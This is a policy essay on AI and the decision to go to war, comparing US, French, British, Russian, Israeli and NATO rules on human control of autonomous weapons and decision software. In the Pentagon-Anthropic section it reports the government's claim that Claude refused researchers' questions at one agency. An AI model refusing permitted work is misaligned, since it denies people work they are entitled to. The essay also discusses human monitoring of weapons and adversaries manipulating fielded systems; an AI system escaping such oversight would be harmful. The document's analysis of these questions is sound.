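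The War Powers Resolution expressly gives the president no new authority, although people often read its 60-day limit as permission to fight for two months. Its bigger weakness is that the 48-hour reporting deadline and the 60-day limit both start only once forces have gone in. Before that, it requires only that the president consult Congress "in every possible instance".

Uncrewed weapons make these limits easier to avoid. The Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the sixtieth day and argued that the campaign did not count as "hostilities", in part because American forces faced little danger. That argument would fit a campaign by drone boats and uncrewed aircraft better than it fit Libya. Such a campaign would also be less likely to count as a war under the Justice Department's test, even if the country under attack considered it one. A president could claim that he did not need a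 vote in Congress and that the sixty-day limit did not apply, and a court would probably decline to rule on the matter.

War powers were under debate in late 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) ranked the response to possible renewed military action against Iran as the second most contentious issue in that autumn's defence negotiations in Congress, after the size of the budget.

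### Whether a president may delegate the decision to a machine

In her 2024 article "Delegating War Initiation to Machines", Ashley Deeks asks whether national law lets leaders delegate the use of force. In an interview on Practice Source, she says the question grew out of her earlier research on national security powers that presidents delegate, often in secret. Her example is President Eisenhower, who authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

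Congress holds the power to declare war, so a president may not delegate it. He might delegate his own power to repel attacks and to order operations that his lawyers consider less than war. A federal statute lets him assign functions to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, but not to software. However, without formally delegating anything to software, he could order the secretary of defense to switch on a system that returns fire under stated conditions, and maintain that he had made the decision and the machine had merely carried it out.

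This defence is convincing when the conditions are narrow, such as a missile on course to hit a ship, but much less so when they require interpretation. American standing rules of engagement let commanders respond to "hostile intent" as well as to a hostile act. An officer judging intent can hesitate, radio the other side or hold fire. If software makes that judgment, the president has approved a category of cases without knowing which cases the software will put in it.

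Deeks's *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018) opens with a scenario on the Estonian-Russian border, where each side's patrol has an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot records gunshots, whereas a Russian sergeant might have seen the man fall.

Deeks urges Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight of AI in decisions to use force. The secrecy of presidential delegations is a good reason to agree with her, since Congress cannot oversee arrangements it does not know about. *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, in the Yale Law Journal, describes how Donald Trump delegated more power to lower-level officials and military officers in his first term. It recommends that reformers look harder at how the executive branch interprets its powers and makes decisions internally, and standing orders for autonomous systems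 are such decisions.

### Four texts on military AI

The four main American texts on military AI, three in force and one a bill, leave Deeks's question open. The table compares them using the same four questions applied to China's papers.

| Text | Does it cover starting a war? | Who must keep control? | Whom does it bind? | What does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | No; it covers weapons | "Commanders and operators" | The Defense Department | Cyber operations, unarmed systems and software that only advises |
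| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | No; it covers the choice of targets | Commanders | The armed forces, with room for exceptions | The ethical guidelines that it calls for |
| NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Not expressly | Nobody specific, though commanders and agency heads are accountable | National security agencies | Any decision that only a person may make |
| Senate committee's defence bill (June 2026) | Only a nuclear launch | "Commanders and operators" | Nobody, unless Congress enacts it | Any other decision to go to war |

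### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012. The Department of Defense last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. A weapon system is autonomous if it can then select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in after launch on a target the operator selected is therefore semi-autonomous.

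Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats say the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

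The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people assume it does. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further human input, and then sets up a procedure for approving them. If a person had to approve every engagement, no weapon would qualify for that procedure. Human judgment can come earlier, when engineers design and test the weapon, when a commander decides to send it out, and when an operator activates it.

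An autonomous weapon normally has to pass a senior review before formal development and again before the forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

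Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Systems that defend a base with people on it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against very fast or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people.
- Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by firing at objects. The department added this group in 2023.
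- Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The rest of the directive still applies to these weapons, including its rules on testing and human judgment. But the 2023 addition could affect how a war starts, because navies send uncrewed vessels to places where they would hesitate to send a crew, including disputed waters. A vessel that could defend itself automatically against an approaching boat might not need the three officials' approval if an operator supervised it, since the boat arguably counts as an object even with sailors aboard. If the operator were watching several vessels at once, the first human decision about the incident might come after the boat had sunk.

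The directive does not address the decision to go to war, because its term "use of force" refers to engaging a target. It excludes cyber capabilities. It also does not cover a program used to warn the president of a likely attack, because such a program is not a weapon.

A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. This requirement reduces the danger of an accidental war, since it should prevent a lost drone from straying into another country and opening fire. It does not help if the commander intends to go further than the president would have allowed.

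Nobody outside the government can tell how well the review works. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reported that officials stopped disclosing even that after the 2023 revision. One Pentagon expert confirmed in August 2023 that the process had begun, but could not discuss it because it was classified. The public does not know whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon, or whether the deputy secretary has ever waived a review.

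### The "AI-first" force and the April targeting doctrine

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become an "AI-first" warfighting force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects followed the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. In those guidelines, set out in a 2021 memo, the Pentagon asked for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

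KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, one per project. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Monitoring is the least that a human on the loop has to do. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the audit is one of the few independent looks at practice.

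In April the military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, but did not release the text. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and described it in a June report that NDTV carried. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

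In the report's terms, the first of these phrases describes a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and the second describes a shift to a human out of the loop. Both are forecasts; the chapter does not approve any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to any that followed. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, and it cannot override a directive.

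Other passages are more cautious. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI has shaped, but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Its AI technologies, the official added, "do not autonomously select or strike targets". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, so some of its statements use that name.)

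The reply is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes the future. It is harder to reconcile with weapons already in service, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun, which can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The statement holds only if the department does not count Phalanx as an AI technology. It also leaves open who decides which decisions are "critical". Going to war would surely qualify, but the official was talking about operations. A statement to a reporter binds the department far less than a directive does, and Directive 3000.09 contains no such guarantee.

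Targeting doctrine applies once political leaders have decided to use force, or while planners prepare in case they do. It could still affect how a war begins, because opening strikes come from target lists that staffs draw up beforehand. Faster targeting gives a president more options early in a crisis, but also less time to reverse an order before it takes effect.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

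President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". It rescinds President Biden's earlier AI memorandum, NSM-25, and the associated guidance, which included a rule on keeping a human in the loop for presidential nuclear decisions.

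NSPM-11 covers earlier steps of the six than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to the intelligence agencies, which handle warning and assessment. Agencies must test their AI systems and make sure the systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. This is human-on-the-loop control, and it suits a drone better than an intelligence estimate. An analyst can correct an estimate only if something suggests it is wrong, and by then the president may have acted on it.

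Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he welcomes its language on accountability, which emphasizes a human chain of command running from the public through the president to the soldier, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher, dismissing the memorandum's commitments to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

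The operative wording is narrower than Horowitz's summary. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, and the obligations in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The paragraph does not mention the use of force. The chain of command appears in the introduction and in the order to revise Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

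The definitions contain something closer to an answer to Deeks, because they describe the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A machine is not an individual, so it cannot be part of that chain. This seems to prevent a president from replacing a commander with software. But it does not prevent a commander from switching on a system that may fire first under standing orders, because using such a system arguably stays within the chain of command. China's white paper has the same limitation.

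The memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue the new directive, which made it due on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of it. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive without releasing it. The 2023 directive remains the latest public version.

The argument over the update's contents began well before the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June that the deadline might be too short to analyse the risks. He asked how the update would protect American troops from friendly fire, and warned that an adversary could trigger an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. A third country, or a faction that wanted a war, could try to start one by making an American system fire on someone else.

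Other papers focused on the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposed a larger change: treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap through which targeting software can go unreviewed just because it fires nothing. Software that helps a president decide whether to fight would still fall outside the directive.

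### The Pentagon and Anthropic

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Many read this as a response to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

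Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the US military used it in operations against Iran. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Negotiations failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing the decision. The designation barred Anthropic's products from the department's contracts.

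The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. If a model refused requests during an operation, people might die. Another argument for the government's position is democratic, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service.

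Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In court, the company argued that it posed no such risk and that the government was punishing it for its views. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, supported the company in October. They described the designation as "conclusion first and justification later" and warned that developers would drop safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

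Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California found the designation under the first statute invalid and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one.

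Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and held that the second statute covers risk from an unreliable product as well as from malice. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) records that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. But the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

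Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court to reject the request, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

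Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, asks in his half of the assessment with Horowitz whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress gets to set limits on military AI. None of the first three can be relied on to do so. A company can set limits only for its own product, and the Pentagon turned to other vendors when Anthropic held to its terms. The executive's standard is "all lawful uses", but Directive 3000.09 already treats autonomous weapons as lawful if they pass review, and the executive can rewrite the directive. The courts ruled on procurement law and free speech, and neither had to decide how much autonomy a weapon may have.

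Nguyen thinks the authority belongs with Congress. Congress can pass a law that binds every supplier and every later president until it repeals that law, and its members answer to voters. But Congress is slow and has a poor record of making presidents respect its war powers.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered advice to leaders. Even if the company had secured both, the Pentagon could still have used Claude to estimate an adversary's intentions or compare options for a first strike, unless another term of use forbade it.

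### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the new command. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, runs the project and reports directly to Hegseth.

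*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the latest timetable for the command, from a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to work with industry and the rest of the force to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems.

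The new commander would have no say over whether the country goes to war, but the command would have an indirect influence by giving regional commanders many more armed machines. In a letter of 19 October, West and his deputy promised that those commanders could choose their own mix of systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the letter lists competitions, exercises and combat performance as the tests that decide which systems the military buys in quantity. A drone would get little credit on these tests for correctly holding its fire during a tense encounter.

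A new combatant command needs statutory authorisation, but under the November memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. He may need to, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts that the annual defence bill would support the command.

### The defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of that bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop, switch to manual control if they failed, and keep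 records of how they selected targets. The bill would also make the directive's review process law and set up a register of failures and near misses.

The Senate text would be stricter than the current directive, which lets reviewers approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. It would make a human on the loop the legal minimum, at least in the sense that someone must be able to watch and intervene, but it would not require a human in the loop. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against adaptive opponents, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

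The draft also requires that systems let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits this provision to Senator Mark Kelly, while the Arms Control Association traces most of the framework to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Like the directive, the provision places responsibility with the people who use weapons and does not mention the president.

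The draft bars machines entirely from only one decision, which is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It has no equivalent ban for conventional attacks or cyber operations, although either could start a war. The draft would require the systems to comply with "international law" as well as the law of armed conflict. On a generous reading, this includes the UN Charter's rules on resort to force. But those rules are poorly suited to a requirement on weapon design, because nobody can design a missile to determine whether its government has a valid claim of self-defence.

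Congress had still not finished the bill in mid-November. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Republicans were trying to secure their priorities before handing over control. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, and the committees must then start again. Reed would then be in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so much of the text on human judgment could return in the next draft.

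## France, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel and NATO

The Senate's text, if it became law, would give American forces a statutory standard for human judgment over weapons. In France, the United Kingdom, Russia and Israel, ministries and armies set their own standards and can change them without a parliamentary vote. NATO's members have agreed on a short list of principles. None of these countries' rules on going to war mentions software.

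### France

The French president commands the armed forces under Article 15 of the Constitution and in practice decides when they fight. Article 35 requires Parliament to authorise a declaration of war, but France now fights without declaring war. For an intervention abroad, the government only has to inform Parliament within three days of the start and explain its aims. Parliament can debate the operation then, but it votes only if the government wants to continue beyond four months.

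President François Hollande sent troops to Mali in January 2013, and Parliament voted on the operation in April, after French and African forces had retaken the main northern cities. A French government has four months before it needs Parliament's approval, about twice what the War Powers Resolution gives an American president. But French governments have held the vote, while the Obama administration argued that the American deadline did not apply.

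The main French text on autonomous weapons is an April 2021 opinion by the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister. The committee wanted France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those on engaging targets, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military command. A partly autonomous weapon, by its definition, may identify, classify and engage targets by itself, but only within limits that a commander has set and the weapon cannot change.

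One of the committee's reasons was that fully autonomous weapons would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how to use its armed forces. This bears directly on starting a war, because a weapon that extended its own mission could draw France into a fight the president had not chosen. An objection based on who controls the army is unusual, since most official objections to autonomous weapons concern the people they might kill, but China's white paper hints at the same worry.

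The distinction protects the president less than it seems to, because the committee would let France use partly autonomous weapons, which could also start a fight if their commander set the limits badly. The committee's definition of full autonomy, like China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, also describes a weapon that few generals would want.

France appears to have loosened its position in November 2026. According to Entrevue, a French magazine, Paris had held for several years that an operator must always intervene in the decision to engage. On 12 November Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of the ministry's AI agency, presented a standard of "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control, which requires an operator to sufficiently understand how the system works and what using it will lead to. Machines could do more by themselves in some situations, notably when intercepting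 enemy drones.

The change may be smaller than Entrevue's account implies, because the ethics committee had already accepted weapons that engage targets within set limits. States and campaigners who want tighter rules ask for "meaningful" control, while the United States uses the looser term "appropriate", so a ministry that uses both words has not committed itself to either position.

In June the ministry had designated military AI an "essential security interest", which speeds up procurement and increases state oversight of the technology. *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'* (Dayanç, 2026) reports that the ministry defines military AI for this purpose as AI built into systems that can use or suppress force. A program that summarises intelligence for the president does not obviously meet that definition. None of these French texts addresses the use of AI in deciding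 whether to go to war.

### The United Kingdom

British governments go to war under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and that ministers now exercise. The prime minister decides, normally with the cabinet, and Parliament has no legal right to a vote. The Ministry of Defence's June 2026 *Defence Investment Plan* refers to military operations "directed by the National Security Council", a committee of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs.

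Since the Iraq war of 2003, governments have accepted a convention that the House of Commons should be able to debate military action before it begins, except in an emergency. In August 2013 MPs rejected strikes on Syria, and David Cameron abandoned them. But Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same against the Houthis in Yemen in 2024. The courts do not enforce the convention, and the government decides what counts as an emergency. Software could leave more time to consult MPs if it gave earlier warning of an attack, but would give ministers a reason to skip consultation if it recommended a response within hours.

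The British Ministry of Defence's current AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

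This makes the promise partly circular. A weapon no longer counts as fully autonomous once the ministry judges that the human involvement in it suits the context, provided someone remains accountable for it. The ministry's earlier definition was so narrow that ministers gave up very little by promising not to build weapons that met it. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, quotes a doctrine publication, since withdrawn, that reserved the term for machines able to understand higher-level intent. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told Parliament that the strict British definition seemed to cover only systems run by highly sophisticated future AI.

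In September 2022 Goldie, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that officials were still working out what "context-appropriate" meant (*Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, followed in November 2024. It turns the ethical principles of the 2022 policy into duties for staff, such as assessing ethical risks and appointing senior officers accountable for responsible AI. The directive applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers software for warning, assessment and planning as well as weapons.

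However, JSP 936 binds only the ministry and the armed forces. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares the government's agreed assessments for the prime minister, sits in the Cabinet Office. The foreign secretary, not the defence secretary, oversees the intelligence agencies MI6 and GCHQ. Much of the advice a prime minister would use to decide whether to fight therefore comes from bodies that the directive does not cover.

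On 30 May 2026, the Financial Times reported in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

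Carns insisted that his views were consistent with government policy, and the wording of the 2022 policy supports him, since it never required a person to choose every target. International lawyers told the newspaper that no specific British commitment forbids removing humans from targeting decisions, but one of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. The newspaper's report is good evidence of a debate inside the government, but it does not show that ministers had decided anything.

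Carns's assurance is the only official reply in the article, but the ministry's answers to Parliament give more of its position. In March an MP asked whether AI companies under contract could be legally required to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance, the two uses at issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In April, Pollard (2026) replied for the ministry in *Armed Forces* that it "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. In July, after the newspaper's report, the Ministry of Defence (2026) called greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority and put its investment in autonomous systems at over £5 billion across four years. These answers are compatible because the ministry decides how much human involvement is appropriate in each context.

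According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months. They inherited a review, begun in February, of the regulations on uncrewed and autonomous systems.

The British army's Asgard programme suggests that the step from advice to action might be small. Its software identifies and prioritises targets and suggests weapons to destroy them, and the head of the army has said that it cuts the process from hours or days to seconds or minutes. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against such systems, acknowledges that a human is in the loop but cites a newspaper report that the system could technically run without human oversight. Officials themselves have suggested that the human-in-the-loop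 arrangement might change. In January the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will work on the "Decide" stage between detecting a target and striking it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes a UK project that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed services and at the strategic level. The staff who prepare options for ministers could then receive output from targeting software before any fighting began.

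Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, identify British reliance on American technology as another weakness. They describe worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" and call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. A rule on human involvement would not help a prime minister if an ally withdrew the software used to produce an assessment.

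The British statement that comes closest to covering a decision to go to war is from February 2026, when Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, told Parliament that people cannot delegate their responsibility and accountability for use-of-force decisions to machines. He was discussing targeting, however, and a promise not to delegate responsibility is weaker than a promise not to delegate the decision. Apart from the 2022 nuclear pledge by Britain, France and the United States, none of these texts specifically covers AI in a prime minister's decision to use force.

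### Russia

Russia's Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, decides whether the president may use the armed forces abroad. If another state attacks Russia or directly threatens to, the president can impose martial law but must inform both houses at once.

The Federation Council has not restrained Vladimir Putin. It unanimously approved the use of force in Ukraine on 1 March 2014, when Russian troops without insignia were already seizing Crimea, and did so again on 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion. In 2009, after the war with Georgia, lawmakers also made it easier for a president to send forces abroad at short notice for purposes such as protecting Russian citizens and repelling attacks on Russian troops, which a president could claim in many wars.

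Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022. Outsiders know it mainly from papers that Russian diplomats have submitted to UN bodies. In these papers, Russia accepts human control as an important limit on autonomous weapons, but argues that each state should choose its own form of control and that direct control need not be the only option. It objects to the term "meaningful human control", which it says has no basis in law and politicises the discussion.

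Russia has a reasonable case for flexibility, because a submarine that searches for mines needs less supervision than an air defence battery near an airport. American diplomats make a similar argument. The two countries differ more in how much outsiders can check. The United States publishes its directive and its procedure for reviewing weapons, while Russia asks other states to trust a standard that they know only in summary.

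The Russian papers contain one concrete requirement, which is that a human operator or a "higher-level control system" must be able to change how a weapon is operating or switch it off. Read literally, this would let one machine supervise another, because the higher-level system doesn't have to include a person.

Evidence about Russian practice comes from Ukraine and concerns weapons used in a war that Putin had already started. The Financial Times wrote in May that Russia was thought to be using Lancet drones to strike autonomously, although the level of human involvement was unclear. Cole and Wilkinson write that in July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement.

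The Russian papers do not address the use of AI in deciding whether to start an armed conflict. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 on the basis of a badly mistaken forecast of Ukrainian resistance. AI might improve such a forecast or make a bad one more persuasive, and a rule about switching off weapons would not affect either outcome.

### Israel

Israel's law is the most explicit of the four about who may start a war. Article 40 of the Basic Law on the government, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution, allows the state to begin a war only if the cabinet decides to. In April 2018 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, let the full cabinet delegate this decision to a smaller committee of ministers. It also began requiring such a decision for any significant military operation almost certain to lead to war.

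The amendment originally let the prime minister and defence minister decide alone in extreme circumstances, but the Knesset repealed that provision in July 2018. The government must notify the Knesset of a decision to go to war but does not need its approval. The security cabinet invoked Article 40 after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

Under the 2018 wording of Article 40, the cabinet's role depends on a forecast. If the air force wants to bomb a weapons depot in a neighbouring country, someone has to estimate whether war is almost certain to follow. If it is not, Article 40 does not require a cabinet decision. Estimating an enemy's reaction is a typical task for decision support software. An estimate of 70 percent instead of 95 could therefore change who decides, even if nobody consulted the software on whether Israel should fight.

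Article 40 also permits military action without a decision to go to war when the action is necessary to defend the state. This exception is sensible because soldiers under attack cannot wait for ministers to meet, but it also leaves room for an automated defence to fire before the cabinet meets.

Israel has no well-known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and its position on AI is known mostly from army statements about targeting. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently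 that each target is lawful.

Amnesty International and a UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through its reported use of Lavender. Israel denies the allegations, which Cole and Wilkinson note have resurfaced in a new documentary, *NAZA*. The army and the magazine agree that a person approves the target but disagree about how much checking that involves. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is in the loop but can hardly test the intelligence behind it. Human review may also have failed in the war with Iran, where an algorithm reportedly picked a school as a target for an American strike and nobody caught the mistake.

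Israel also has automated weapons on its borders, where a new conflict could easily begin. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes fixed guns there that can automatically aim and fire at approaching people or vehicles, but this does not show that the army lets them fire without an operator's approval. The army's assurances about analysts and officers cover targets, not AI advice to the ministers who decide on war.

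### NATO

NATO cannot take its members to war against their will. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". The North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members sit, decides by consensus, so any government can block a NATO operation. Members can still fight outside NATO without the Council's agreement, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003.

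An incident in May 2026 shows the value of a slow collective decision. Two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory within the Latvian military was that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly because of Russian jamming. If the drones had been Russian, the allies would have had to decide whether a machine's mistake amounted to an armed attack.

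Consensus works as a check partly because governments judge the evidence separately, as France and Germany did in 2003 when they opposed the invasion of Iraq. This independence could weaken if allies all relied on the same software. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, the American targeting and intelligence system made by Palantir. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *French army ministry to set up centre for defence-related AI* describes Europe as reliant on American companies such as Palantir for much of its AI-enabled military software. Allies can still use their own intelligence and disagree about what to do. But if 32 governments accept the same machine-generated estimate, their agreement is less of a check than 32 separate assessments would be.

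NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI in general, so they cover systems that give advice as well as weapons. Explainability matters most for a decision to go to war, because an ally that cannot tell why a system predicts an attack has little basis for objecting. But the principles are a political commitment and do not specify who must exercise judgment. They would probably not stop members from relaxing their own rules. Several members were debating whether to do so in 2026, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

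Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls the strategy the strongest international commitment to responsible military AI up to that time. She argues that command can keep people responsible for a machine without constant direct control. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients specify their treatment in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first study a system in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a pace people can follow, and then authorise its future actions. She reasons that people cannot speed up careful deliberation, so they should do it before a crisis.

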